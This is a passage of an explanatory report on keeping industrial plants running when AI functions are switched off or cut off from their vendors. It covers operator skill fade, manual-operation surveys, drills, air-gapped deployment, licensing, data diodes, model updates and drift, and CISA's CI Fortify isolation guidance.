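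Manual control is one skill that staff lose without practice. In studies that Bainbridge cites, experienced staff moved a process to a new level smoothly and with few adjustments, while under inexperienced staff it swung back and forth around the target. Someone who has watched an automated process for years may handle it like a beginner. That person will also struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own last adjustment. Taking over demands more skill than running the plant on an ordinary day, because something has usually gone wrong by then.

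Knowledge of the process fades too. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Classroom teaching can't replace that experience. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. If the same is true of AI, the worst effects will come years after installation, as the people who remember running the plant without it retire, so a pilot project of a year or two would not reveal them.

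Even skilled staff need time to understand what a plant is doing before they take over. Bainbridge notes that people who controlled a process by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who takes over suddenly has to act without that preparation. In the earlier tank example, staff could complete the handover in time and still not understand what the plant was doing.

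Staff also can't be relied on to spot the failure. Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge writes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Requiring a written log doesn't solve this, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because staff rarely have to step in.

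Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop staff from switching it to manual control. She took this as a sign of how much it matters to people to know they could take over if they had to.

Bainbridge was writing about rule-based automation, and her advice on monitoring is harder to apply to AI. She recommended that if staff must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a pace that they can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. Many trained models cannot do this. But taking over may be easier than it was in her examples, because an AI function is often added to conventional automation that keeps running without it. Staff at such a plant are most likely to have lost their judgement about targets, alarms and maintenance. Many will have lost the feel for moving a valve long before, when the conventional automation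 arrived.

Her paper reports no experiment of its own and gives no rate at which skills fade, so an operator can't use it to work out how often staff should practise.

### What the 15% figure measures

In a SANS survey cited by the OT Cyber Coalition, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026). The coalition's report, *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, released on 17 November 2026, draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and makes 18 recommendations to the US Congress and the Administration.

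According to Zorz, the 696 practitioners surveyed in 2026 about losing an automation vendor were also asked whether critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours without centralised SCADA or DCS control. SCADA and DCS are the systems through which a control room supervises a plant. Fifteen percent said they were fully capable, 34% said they were partially capable and 40% did not know. The remaining 11% presumably said they were not capable or gave no answer.

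The question did not mention AI, and it describes a more serious loss than switching off an AI function:

| What the plant has lost | What still works | What staff have to do |
|---|---|---|
| The AI function | Local controllers and the control-room system | Choose targets, judge alarms and plan maintenance |
| The control-room system as well | Local controllers, pumps and valves | Read gauges and change settings at each piece of equipment |
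| The local controllers as well | Pumps and valves with hand controls | Start, stop and adjust each device by hand |

SANS asked about plants running without their control-room system, and some respondents may have imagined losing the local controllers too. A plant that can run by hand can also run without AI, so if the answers are accurate, at least 15% of respondents' organisations could manage without AI. The true share could be much higher, because a plant that couldn't cope with losing its control-room system or local controllers could still run for months without its AI.

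The accuracy of these answers is doubtful. Zorz describes the respondents as the people who would run the manual controls, but Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, calls them industrial security professionals. The previous year's survey supports Hinton's description, since the four most common roles listed among its 330 respondents were all in security (Christopher, 2025, *State of ICS/OT Security 2025*). A security analyst may well not know whether the night shift can set a chlorine dose by hand, which could account for many of the "don't know" answers. Seven vendors, several of which sell network monitoring, sponsored the 2026 survey, and SANS itself sells training, so all of them benefit if operators feel unprepared.

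The 15% figure also has no clear trend. The 2025 survey did not ask about manual operation. In 2023, SANS found that 56% of organisations had a documented plan, tested in exercises, for running at reduced capacity or manually during a cyber incident. But having such a plan is less demanding than sustaining two days of safe production, so the difference between 56% and 15% is not evidence of a decline.

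Executives were far more optimistic. In a separate survey, SANS asked them what would happen if an attack fully compromised their business IT. All who answered expected production to continue, 38% indefinitely on isolated control systems and 62% for a time on manual controls. Hinton points out that SANS does not say how many executives answered, and that executives and practitioners answered different questions.

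In the same survey, 68% of respondents said losing one or two key people would delay incident response or put it at severe risk, and only 5% reported no reliance on key people. At a plant that has used AI for years, the same few veterans may be the only ones who remember how to run it without AI. A third of respondents are deploying AI or automation to cover possible staff shortages, which could make the problem worse by leaving fewer people able to take over.

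### Practice without the AI

The most direct remedy is to switch the AI off regularly and let staff do its work. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift as an idea for discussion, but did not test it. The daily switching in the cooling trial tested the rule-based program but did not measure anyone's skill. Staff need to make the decisions themselves during these periods, because if a conventional program takes over, they only practise supervising that program.

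The schedule has to give every crew shifts without the AI. Suppose a plant turns the AI off one day in ten and has five crews covering two 12-hour shifts a day. That makes 73 shifts a year without AI, so each crew would work about 15 of them, or roughly one every 25 days. If the AI is always off on a weekday morning, when the engineers are in, the night crews may get no practice.

When the AI only advises, staff can stay in practice more simply by writing down their own dose, forecast or diagnosis before the screen shows the model's. This requires no change to the plant and builds a record of how often the staff and the model were each right. It adds work, so it is best done on quiet shifts. Bainbridge cites a study in which people performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

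### Simulators and drills

Some failures are too dangerous to practise on a live plant, so staff need a simulator. Bainbridge thought a very simple simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but only a realistic one could teach fast, accurate reactions. Still pictures of a control panel can train people to recognise some faults, but faults that appear as a change over time require a simulator that shows the change. No simulator can include a fault that nobody has thought of, so for extreme situations Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies rather than specific responses.

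The AI exercises should include a model whose output is wrong but plausible, such as a recommended dose that drifts slightly lower every hour. An announced shutdown lets staff practise taking over, but not deciding whether they need to.

US agencies already recommend this kind of preparation for cyber incidents. *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology*, from CISA and three other agencies, urges operators to practise and maintain the ability to run OT manually, and to test standby systems and failsafe mechanisms routinely. Few operators appear to do so. In the 2026 survey, 29% tested their resilience plans at least once a year and 16% had never formally tested them. The 2025 figures were 32% and 16%.

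The evidence that drills help is encouraging but weak. Of the organisations that test every year and have fully included control systems in their continuity plans, 46% expected to restore their most critical facility within a day of an attack, compared with 27% of all respondents. These figures are the respondents' own estimates, although Muncaster writes that the organisations in the first group "can" recover that fast. Hinton mentions research by the data-security company Cohesity in which real recoveries took about twice as long as planned. Organisations that test every year may also have more money and staff, which would speed up recovery with or without drills.

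Drills also need to include the people who would run the plant by hand, as SANS recommends. Executives reported that enterprise IT security staff are required at 83% of their OT tabletop exercises (discussions of an imagined incident), but plant managers and frontline staff at only 58%. In SANS's 2025 survey, organisations that felt fully prepared were 66% more likely than others to include field technicians, though feeling prepared is weaker evidence than a measured result.

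### Instruments, procedures and enough people

Staff who take over need readings that don't depend on the AI. Bainbridge relayed a suggestion to wire the main process readings directly to their displays and use computer screens for the detail. At a water works, a gauge on the tank and a hand-held chlorine test would serve much the same purpose. Staff should use them on ordinary days too, so they know what normal readings look like and notice when an instrument is faulty.

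CISA and its co-authors also recommend clear written procedures for all operations, interventions and incidents. These are useful for anything the operator can decide in advance, such as who may take over, which selector to turn and what dose to start with in given river conditions. An operator that installs a dosing model should keep the old dosing table and check it every year. But Bainbridge warned that procedures cannot cover every possibility, and that staff trained only to follow instructions are poorly prepared for situations the procedures leave out.

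Running a plant by hand also takes more people. Suppose a plant needs one person per 12-hour shift when its automation is running and four when it isn't, and nobody works two shifts in a row. It then needs eight qualified people a day to run manually. A plant that employs six can fill the first shift but has only two people for the second, so it can't last 24 hours, let alone the 48 in the SANS question. Losing only the AI might require just one extra person per shift, but an operator that justifies buying AI by cutting staff should still check that the remaining staff can cover a week without it.

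### Processes that nobody ran by hand

Manual operation is the wrong standard for some equipment. The microgrid controller described earlier made a decision every 3.2 milliseconds, too fast for any person to replace it, however well trained. For failures that develop within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, Bainbridge called for a reliable automatic response, whatever the investment. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the process should not be built. She considered manual shutdown usable only if the process can be left for several minutes while someone works out what is happening.

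For fast processes, then, the realistic fallback is conventional automation, but that also depends on skilled people. Engineers tune a controller to the plant's current equipment and demand, so after five years of new pumps and changed demand, the old settings may no longer work well. Someone has to know how to retune the controller, and control-room staff have to know the process well enough to tell whether the controller is working properly. An operator can lose both skills while the AI runs the plant, just as it can lose the ability to dose by hand.

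A new plant designed around AI has no old settings to return to and no veterans who remember them. Its operator could run it on conventional control through the first summer and winter before letting the AI control anything. That would delay the AI's savings by a year, but staff would learn how the plant behaves in both seasons, and engineers would have a tuned fallback to compare the AI against.

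## How can an AI system run without a connection to its vendor?

An AI system can run without a connection to its vendor only if inference takes place on site and the product does not need the vendor for other functions, such as a licence check or a login. This applies whether the connection has failed or the operator never wanted one.

### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | What crosses the site boundary | What fails when the link drops |
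|---|---|---|
| Vendor cloud | Plant data goes out; answers or commands come back | The AI function, at once |
| Push to the cloud | Plant data goes out; nothing returns to the plant network | New recommendations; plant equipment carries on as before |
| On-premises with a vendor link | Licence checks, telemetry, updates and remote support | Often nothing at first, then whatever needed the vendor's approval |
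| Air-gapped | Only what people carry in or out | Nothing, as there is no link, though the licence can expire and the model can go stale |

If a model in the vendor's cloud sets the chlorine dose at a water works, a broken cable has the same effect as switching the model off without warning. The works therefore needs an automatic handover to fallback control. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published in January 2026 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and seven partner agencies, advises operators to consider this before they approve any connection to OT. It says the business case should cover what happens if the link fails and whether relying on the link would make the site harder to isolate in an emergency.

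A plant can send data to the vendor's cloud for analysis without depending on the connection to operate, as long as it can wait for the result. The plant sends out copies of its readings, the model analyses them, and staff read the recommendation on an office computer and decide whether to act. If software then sends the new setpoint back automatically, the plant depends on the vendor's cloud again.

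An on-premises product with a vendor link is the hardest to judge, because it can run for weeks without the link before it stops. Suppose it checks its licence every 7 days and allows 30 days' grace after a failed check. If the link fails just after a successful check, the product stops 37 days later. Unplugging the cable for a weekend would not reveal this dependence. Engineers can find it sooner by disconnecting a test copy and setting its clock forward.

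### What the site has to hold

An air-gapped site needs its own copy of everything that a connected product fetches from elsewhere.

| Needed on site | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Model weights (the trained parameters) and the software that runs them | There is no inference |
| Hardware, with spares | One failed part stops the AI until a delivery arrives |
| A licence that works offline | The software refuses to start, or stops on a set date |
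| An identity service | Staff cannot log in |
| A time source | Clocks drift apart, valid security certificates look expired and log entries fall out of order |
| Reference data, such as weather forecasts | The model runs on old or missing inputs |
| Log storage | Nobody can reconstruct what the AI did |
| Manuals, installers and diagnostic tools | Staff cannot repair or rebuild the system |

An AI system that runs on site may still need outside data, which is easy to overlook. For example, a model that forecasts water demand may run on a computer in the control room but get tomorrow's temperature from a weather website. At an air-gapped waterworks, someone has to bring in the weather forecast each day, or engineers have to train a version of the model that doesn't use it.

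A vendor can license software for offline use with a signed file that names an expiry date and a particular computer, a small licence server at the site, or a physical key that plugs into the machine. If a licence is tied to one computer and that computer fails, the operator has to wait for the vendor to issue a new file for the spare. Operators can avoid this delay by obtaining the spare's licence when they buy the product. Owl Cyber Defense, which sells equipment for isolated networks, mentions licensing servers among the dependencies that operators should address when they plan for recovery under CI Fortify, a US initiative on isolating infrastructure.

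The supporting services sometimes need more hardware than the AI does. Microsoft's Azure Local runs the company's cloud services on a customer's own machines, and its "disconnected operations" option does so with no link to Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's list of the services that then run locally includes the management portal, access control, a store for passwords and keys, and a registry of software packages. The minimum for the preview release was three machines with 96 GB of memory and 24 processor cores each, and the management software alone took at least 64 GB before the customer ran any AI model. The guide *Connected → Disconnected Azure Local* adds monitoring and DNS (the service that turns names into network addresses) to the list, and describes disconnection as the most complex stage of leaving the cloud. A power company with its own data centre can handle this work, but a small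 water works would do better with AI that runs inside equipment it already maintains.

### How much memory a model needs

For a large language model, the main hardware limit is usually memory, because all the weights have to be loaded at once. The sum is

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 GB of memory if each parameter takes 16 bits (70 billion × 16 ÷ 8 bits per byte). Engineers can round the parameters to 4 bits each, which reduces this to 35 GB. The rounded model loses some accuracy, so the operator should test it and not rely on results for the original.

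The model also needs working memory to store intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) in the text it is reading. In one common design of this size, each token takes 80 layers × 2 sets × 1,024 numbers × 2 bytes, or about 0.33 MB, so a 30,000-token manual takes about 10 GB. Ten people querying ten different manuals at once would need about 100 GB, nearly three times as much as the 4-bit weights.

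Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 GB of memory in its standard version. One H100 can hold the 4-bit model and serve about four of those people, while the 16-bit model needs two H100s, which can serve about two people. The largest open-weight models, which anyone can download, are far bigger. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) puts Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, at 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at 4 bits per parameter, the model takes up 1,400 GB and needs 18 H100s, before counting working memory.

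A typical anomaly detector is tiny by comparison. Suppose a small neural network compresses readings from 20 sensors to 8 numbers, then reconstructs the original 20. It learns to reconstruct normal readings well, so a poor reconstruction suggests a fault. With one layer of 64 units on each side of the 8, it has 3,740 parameters. At 4 bytes each, they take about 15 kilobytes, roughly a nine-millionth of the 16-bit language model. Each check takes about 3,600 multiplications, which a modern controller can do between readings. Such a detector doesn't need the vendor's servers for computing power, so if it stops working offline, the cause is how the vendor built the product.

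### One-way links

An operator that uses AI outside the plant network can still limit what comes back. NCSC and its partners advise that every connection should start from inside the OT network, so that no port is open to incoming connections. Data can still travel both ways once a connection is open. When someone opens a web page, their computer starts the connection and the page comes back over it, and a harmful reply could come back the same way.

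A data diode physically limits data to travelling in one direction. In a typical design, an optical fibre connects a light source on one side to a light detector on the other, with no hardware for sending anything back. No setting can reverse the flow, so a configuration mistake can't open a path into the plant as it can with a firewall.

For plant data, the agencies recommend copying past readings from the historian, the database that stores them, through a one-way link to a second historian in a buffer network between the plant and business networks. AI tools can then query the copy without accessing plant systems. The receiver can't confirm delivery over a one-way link, so systems built around data diodes tend to number their messages and repeat important ones. This lets the receiver detect gaps and fill most of them.

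A diode controls only the direction in which data flows. It does not check whether the data is accurate or harmless. Some designers add a second diode facing the other way so that software can exchange requests and replies. NCSC and its partners call this an "anti-pattern", a common design to avoid, if it relies on software on the plant side to process untrusted content. The second diode gives outsiders a way to send in harmful data, which the first was installed to prevent.

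An outbound-only link also doesn't keep plant data private, because whoever runs the receiving system gets everything the plant sends. Encryption protects the data in transit, but a cloud model normally has to work on decrypted readings, which the vendor can then store or train on. An intruder in the vendor's network can't reach the pumps through a diode but may still learn exactly how they run. To reduce that exposure, the operator has to send less data. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate suggest moving only the required features or summaries out of OT. For example, a maintenance model may need hourly vibration averages but not the network diagram.

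Operators can run the AI on site in its own isolated network, with a data diode that lets data pass only from the plant to the AI. The AI then can't send commands to the plant, and the data stays on site if the AI's network has no other exit. NCSC and its partners describe a similar use, in which a diode feeds logs into an isolated security-monitoring system. Placing the AI behind a diode suits AI that only advises, because an AI that controls equipment has to be inside the plant network, where a diode can't separate it from the equipment.

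The agencies say that in an emergency a site may be able to keep its outbound diode links running while it cuts every other connection, though it may need extra checks that the incoming data is within the expected range. A cloud model could then keep receiving readings from the isolated plant, if the network beyond the diode still works.

### Carrying an update across an air gap

Copying a model into an air-gapped site is simple. *Microsoft Foundry Local* (da5is, 2026) gives the steps for Microsoft's tool for running models on a single computer. The user puts the model's folder, a small description file and an offline installer on a USB key, installs the program on the disconnected machine and copies the files across. The example is a language model with half a billion parameters that runs on an ordinary processor. At a plant, most of the work is checking that the new files are safe and better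 than the old ones.

First, staff need to know that the files are genuine. Google tells customers of its air-gapped cloud to verify the software with a checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents, using either SHA256 or MD5. SHA256 is the better choice, because researchers have long been able to make two different files with the same MD5 code. A matching checksum shows that the file did not change after someone calculated the code, but it offers no protection if an attacker replaced both the file and the published checksum. A digital signature protects against this because only the holder of the vendor's private key can produce it. The site checks the signature with a matching public key, which it should have received earlier by a separate route.

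Staff then scan the files on a computer that is not part of the plant network. Even updates from a trusted vendor need scanning, since NCSC and its partners list vulnerable software updates and infected devices among the ways that contamination enters OT. Some model file formats can also include program code that runs when the model loads. A format that holds only numbers is safer, but a virus scan cannot show whether the model is good.

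The site should use dedicated storage devices for the physical transfer and record who carries them. A device can also carry data out of the plant, so staff should check or wipe it before it leaves.

Engineers first test a new model on a spare machine inside the site. They replay recorded plant data, including past faults, through the old and new models and examine every case where the results differ. The new model then runs on live data without controlling any equipment. Engineers should test at the site even if the vendor has already tested the model, because the vendor probably does not have the plant's fault records.

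To be able to roll back an update, staff need to keep the previous weights, software, settings and alarm thresholds as one set, because an old model with new thresholds may behave like neither version. An update may also convert the database to a format that the old software can't read, so engineers should rehearse the rollback on the test machine before they install the update in the plant.

### How a model goes stale

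A model loses accuracy as conditions change, whether it runs online or offline, for example when pumps wear or a new housing estate alters demand. A connected vendor might notice the loss from telemetry, but at an air-gapped site the operator has to detect it.

The most reliable check is to compare the model's predictions with what happened. Suppose a demand model's weekly error averages 3.0% when it is new, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. A common rule in statistical process control, a long-established method of quality checking, is to investigate any result more than three standard deviations from the average. The upper limit would be 3.0 + 3 × 0.4 = 4.2%. If the error grows by 0.1 points a week, it takes about 12 weeks to reach that limit, so engineers often add a second rule, such as investigating after eight weeks in a row above the average. CISA and the Australian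 Signals Directorate mention statistical process control as a way to detect outliers in a maintenance model's predictions.

This comparison is too slow for rare events. If a pump fails once a year, it would take many years to show that a failure-warning model has become worse. The operator can instead check whether current sensor readings still fall within the range of the training data. This requires a summary of that data from the vendor, which the operator should get before disconnecting. Rerunning a fixed set of old test cases is useful after an update but can't detect drift between updates, because neither the model nor the cases change.

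Once staff find drift, someone has to retrain the model. A small anomaly detector can learn from new readings on an ordinary computer at the site. Retraining a large language model is much harder. A common method needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a 70-billion-parameter model would need about 1,120 GB, eight times the memory needed to run it at 16 bits. Methods that train only a small add-on need far less. For a model that answers questions about documents, staff can often avoid retraining by adding the new documents to its search index.

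An operator that lacks the equipment or skills to retrain the model on site has to carry plant data out to the vendor or wait for a general update. If it carries the data out, the air gap no longer keeps that data private. If it waits, the model stays inaccurate for longer.

### Products for disconnected use

The large cloud companies now sell generative AI that runs fully offline. Google has offered its Gemini models on the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud since August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). Google first surveys the site for space, power, cooling and connectivity, and a hardware supplier then ships complete racks. Google also sells a connected version, which runs Gemini on the customer's premises, but Google stays in charge of the software. Both versions have the same name, so a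 buyer who needs an air gap has to check which one the quotation covers.

There is little public evidence of how well Gemini works offline in industry. Google's own announcement, *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026), quotes the chief executive of Samsung SDS as saying that running Gemini locally has improved predictive maintenance and quality control in manufacturing. The quotation includes no figures and does not specify whether this was the air-gapped version.

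A vendor can keep considerable control without a connection, as Google does through its licence terms. Customers must install each new release within 30 days of notice, which leaves little time for the testing described above and could force a water works to change its software during a summer peak. They must also protect the model weights with access logs and secured rooms. If they don't, Google may suspend their use of its models, though at an air-gapped site it presumably has to rely on the customer to comply. When the subscription ends, customers must stop using the software and delete all copies, including any version of Gemini that they have tuned with their own data and exported.

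Microsoft (2026) announced in February that disconnected operations for Azure Local had become available, and that its Foundry Local service could now run large models at fully disconnected sites. However, Microsoft's later *What is Foundry Local on Azure Local?* describes the service as a preview available only on request. The service is relevant to plants because it can also run predictive models, which account for most AI use in OT.

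To buy the disconnected version of Azure Local, customers need an active Azure subscription, Microsoft's approval and a connected computer for the download. Directions on Microsoft (2025), an independent analyst, reported that they also had to show a "validated business need", which Microsoft did not define. It added that updates had become monthly and that customers had to stay within six months of the current release to get support. A plant that updates twice a year therefore has no time to spare if a test fails. An opinion piece in Computer Weekly called the February release a controlled-access preview under another name, because Microsoft could take up to ten business days to approve or refuse a purchase.

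Specialist suppliers offer offline AI too. Energy Daily reports that Gamma2, a model for nuclear plants from the company Nuclearn, assists operations at 23 reactors and can run air-gapped or on-premises. That figure does not separate air-gapped sites from connected ones. The article also repeats a claim that Gamma2 cuts the time for some tasks by up to 98%, which is a best-case figure.

### On-site AI at Diablo Canyon

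The best-documented deployment in infrastructure is at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear power plant in California. Its owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), installed eight H100 chips there in late 2024 to run Neutron, a document search tool from the start-up Atomic Canyon. The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025) reports that the companies set it up without cloud access to keep sensitive documents on site. At 80 GB each, the chips have 640 GB of memory in total, easily enough for a 70-billion-parameter model but less than half of what Kimi K3 needs at 4 bits.

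Atomic Canyon downloaded about 53 million pages of public documents from the US nuclear regulator and trained its models away from the plant, on the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL). The plant's internal documents entered the system later, for it to search and summarise. A vendor can therefore build a specialised model without the operator's confidential records, at least where good public data exists, though few water companies could find as much public material on a subject such as chlorine dosing.

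Neutron was available to all 1,300 workers by autumn 2025, according to Business Insider's *California's last nuclear power plant has turned to AI* (2026). A PG&E executive told the outlet that collecting the documents for a safety valve investigation would once have taken a team of 12 about 180 days, and that a team of the same size could do it in 40 with Neutron. This is one example from the customer, and the 180 days is an estimate of how long the work would have taken without Neutron.

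The deployment is better evidence that AI can run on-premises than that it can run behind a strict air gap. Business Insider writes that Neutron connects to the plant's six record systems "via the internet, not the cloud", which probably means the plant's internal network. Neither account explains how updates arrive or whether the vendor has remote access. The tool also does not help run the reactors. If it fails, workers go back to searching the databases and paper files themselves, so the plant can tolerate an outage that would be unacceptable in a control function.

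### How far offline models trail the leaders

Operators that run language models offline usually have to choose between a closed model under licence, such as Gemini, and an open-weight model. With an open-weight model, the operator keeps its own copy and no vendor has to renew anything, subject to the terms of its licence. The price is somewhat lower ability, though the gap is now a matter of months:

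| Source | What it compares | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | The leading open-weight model on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task a model can complete | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity tasks | 6 to 7 months |

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. Kimi K3.1 Pro led, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI used its own index of many benchmarks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from the evaluator METR, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's cybersecurity index.

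The model running in a plant is usually further behind the leading models than a new open-weight release is. If an open-weight model is 3 months behind when it comes out, engineers take 2 months to test it and the plant changes models every 6 months, the model in use is between 5 and 11 months behind. The best open-weight models may also be too large for the site's hardware, in which case the operator has to use a smaller and weaker one.

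The lag makes no difference for most work in OT, because anomaly detectors, demand forecasts and dosing models are small predictive models whose quality depends mainly on the plant's own data. It should also matter little for document search, where a model mostly has to find and summarise the right page. Mozilla concludes that either kind of model is adequate for tasks under eight hours. But METR's measure is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, so staff would need to check the work of both.

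The gap matters more for long engineering tasks, such as rewriting old control programs. It matters most for security work, where the measured lag is largest and an attacker may be using a newer model than the plant. A plant may therefore want the best closed model available to search its control software for weaknesses, but that model often runs only in a vendor's cloud. Using it would mean sending the vendor control logic and network diagrams, the data the plant has the most reason to keep on site.

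## What if someone other than the operator cuts off the AI?

Events outside the operator's control can cut off a model that runs in a vendor's cloud. The vendor can suspend the account, the cloud or the connection to it can fail, an attack can force the operator to disconnect, and a government may order the vendor to shut the model down. Fallback control has to take over in each case, just as when staff switch the AI off themselves, but here they don't choose the moment and may not know how long the AI will be unavailable.

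### Suspensions, outages and breaches

On 22 July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft owns 49%. The European Union had imposed sanctions on Nayara on 18 July. Staff lost their Outlook email and Teams accounts. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, arguing that it had paid for its licences and that neither US nor Indian law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services by 30 July. The case involved office software, not AI, but a vendor could suspend a cloud model in the same way. An operator with foreign owners or vendors should count sanctions among the reasons its AI might stop, even if it pays its bills.

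A cloud can also fail by accident. On 29 October 2025, a faulty configuration change at Microsoft disrupted its Azure cloud for more than eight hours. Alaska Airlines' website and online check-in failed, and passengers had to see an agent at the airport. A telecoms failure can also cut operators off from a cloud that is still working. iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops* describes a nationwide outage at the Australian carrier Telstra on 8 July 2026, which interrupted emergency calls, card payments and regional trains in Victoria. AI had no reported part in either outage. A backup model from a second cloud company won't help in an outage like Telstra's if both services reach the operator over the same carrier's network.

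The vendor may also suffer an attack. Itron supplies technology to water, gas and electricity companies in more than 100 countries. In 2026 it disclosed that intruders had gained access to its internal systems, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *CISA's "CI Fortify" Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026). Neither the firm nor CSO Online, in *CISA pushes critical infrastructure operators to prepare to work in isolation* (2026), mentions AI or any interruption to a utility's service. After a breach like this, customers have to decide whether to stay connected while the vendor investigates or disconnect as a precaution. To decide well, they need to know what will stop working if they disconnect.

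### CI Fortify

CISA launched CI Fortify on 5 May 2026 to prepare operators for such a decision in a much larger crisis. It asks them to develop the ability to disconnect vital OT from business networks and third parties while continuing essential service (isolation), and to restore systems that an attacker has damaged, while still isolated if necessary (recovery).

CISA asks operators to plan for a conflict in which telecommunications, the internet, vendors and service providers are all unreliable. It also asks them to assume that "threat actors will have some access to the OT network", according to its web page, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. That assumption comes from experience with Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that US officials began trying to remove from American infrastructure in 2023. Removal has not been enough, according to The Record's *New CISA initiative aims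 for critical infrastructure to operate offline during cyberattacks*, because some victims had been compromised since 2019 and the group keeps stolen passwords so that it can return. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, denied that the initiative was aimed at any one country. He said AI was one reason for it, because he expects AI to make attacks faster.

Less sophisticated attackers have reached water systems too. In July, a coordinated attack disrupted OT at water utilities in Minnesota, according to *CISA unveils a six-step blueprint for isolating critical infrastructure during cyberattacks* (Plumb, 2026). *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that by October, attacks had affected hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the affected devices had default passwords or no password, and should not have been on the internet.

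Isolating a plant stops an intruder who is already inside from sending instructions, but it doesn't remove any malicious software they have installed. Operators therefore can't assume that an AI function still running in the isolated plant is trustworthy, because the intruder may have altered the model or the sensor readings it uses. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025), on which CISA modelled its own initiative, advises operators to keep tested offline backups of firmware, configurations and processes so that they can rebuild vital systems completely. An operator with on-site AI would also need to back up the model weights, alarm thresholds and licence files.

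CISA wants operators to be able to run safely in isolation "for weeks to months". Australia deliberately set its target at three months. Heidi Hutchison, an official at the Australian Signals Directorate, told iTnews that a business might manage without its billing system for a week or two, but that three months would hurt. The same is true of many AI functions. A plant can manage without its maintenance model for two weeks by postponing some decisions. Over three months, staff have to make those decisions, so they need an inspection schedule that doesn't rely on the model.

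The first step in CISA's plan is to identify critical customers, such as hospitals or military bases, and set a minimum level of service for them. The operator then works out which OT assets it needs to provide that service. Prioritizing customers is easier in some sectors than in others. Andersen noted that an energy company can choose to supply one customer over another when capacity is short, but water systems aren't designed to work that way.

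An AI function is vital if the plant can't meet the service target without it. In that case, the model and everything it needs have to be inside the isolated network. If the plant can meet the target without the AI, the operator can let the AI stop, as long as the fallback can last for months. Most operators will find it cheaper to avoid making AI vital.

### Finding every connection

On 28 July 2026, CISA (2026) announced more detailed joint guidance on how to isolate vital systems. The Australian Signals Directorate developed the guidance, *CI Fortify* (2026), with CISA, the FBI and the national cybersecurity agencies of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its six steps for operators are to identify their vital systems, identify critical customers, group networks by how critical and trusted they are, map every connection, build points where they can separate the networks, and write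 and test an isolation plan. The agencies don't mention AI, but the steps apply to it directly.

For each connection, the agencies want operators to record who owns the systems at either end, which third party provides it, what information crosses it and how quickly the operator must restore it. They want the list to cover cloud services, including "private" clouds, and vendors' remote access. Applied to two AI functions at an imaginary water works, the record might look like this:

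| What to record | Demand forecast in the vendor's cloud | Dosing model on site, with a licence server |
|---|---|---|
| System at the other end | The vendor's cloud account | A server on the company's business network |
| Third parties involved | AI vendor, cloud company, telecoms carrier | AI vendor, which issues the licence |
| What crosses the link | Flow and level readings go out; a forecast comes back | A licence check every 7 days |
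| How long the AI runs without it | Until the last forecast expires, about a day | 30 to 37 days |
| What takes over | A table of past demand by season and weekday | The old dosing table, with staff choosing the dose |

The dosing model's licence is too short for a long isolation, even though the model runs at the works. Under the licence terms in the earlier example, the software stops 30 to 37 days after the operator disconnects, so in a 90-day isolation the works would be without the model for the last 53 to 60 days.

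TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation* reports that CISA has asked makers of control systems to identify contract terms and licences tied to server connections that could prevent operators from acting in an emergency or practising for one. An operator that finds such a licence can ask for one that works offline or move the licence server inside the OT network. It should not count on phoning the vendor for an emergency key. The joint guidance warns that operators will compete for vendors, integrators and supplies in a crisis, so hundreds of customers may be asking the vendor for keys at once.

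A list of connections to vendors won't show dependencies within the operator's own company. The agencies list shared login services, time sources, storage, backups and security certificates, and shared virtualisation, in which several systems run as separate virtual computers on one physical machine. AI makes shared virtualisation more likely because powerful AI chips are expensive, so a company may run its plant model on the same machines as its office AI. The plant would then lose the model when it cut off the business network, even though the machines are in the same building.

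An operator can isolate its vital network during an attack only if it has already physically separated that network from the others, so that they share no active equipment, such as switches or computers.

### Cutting off the AI in stages

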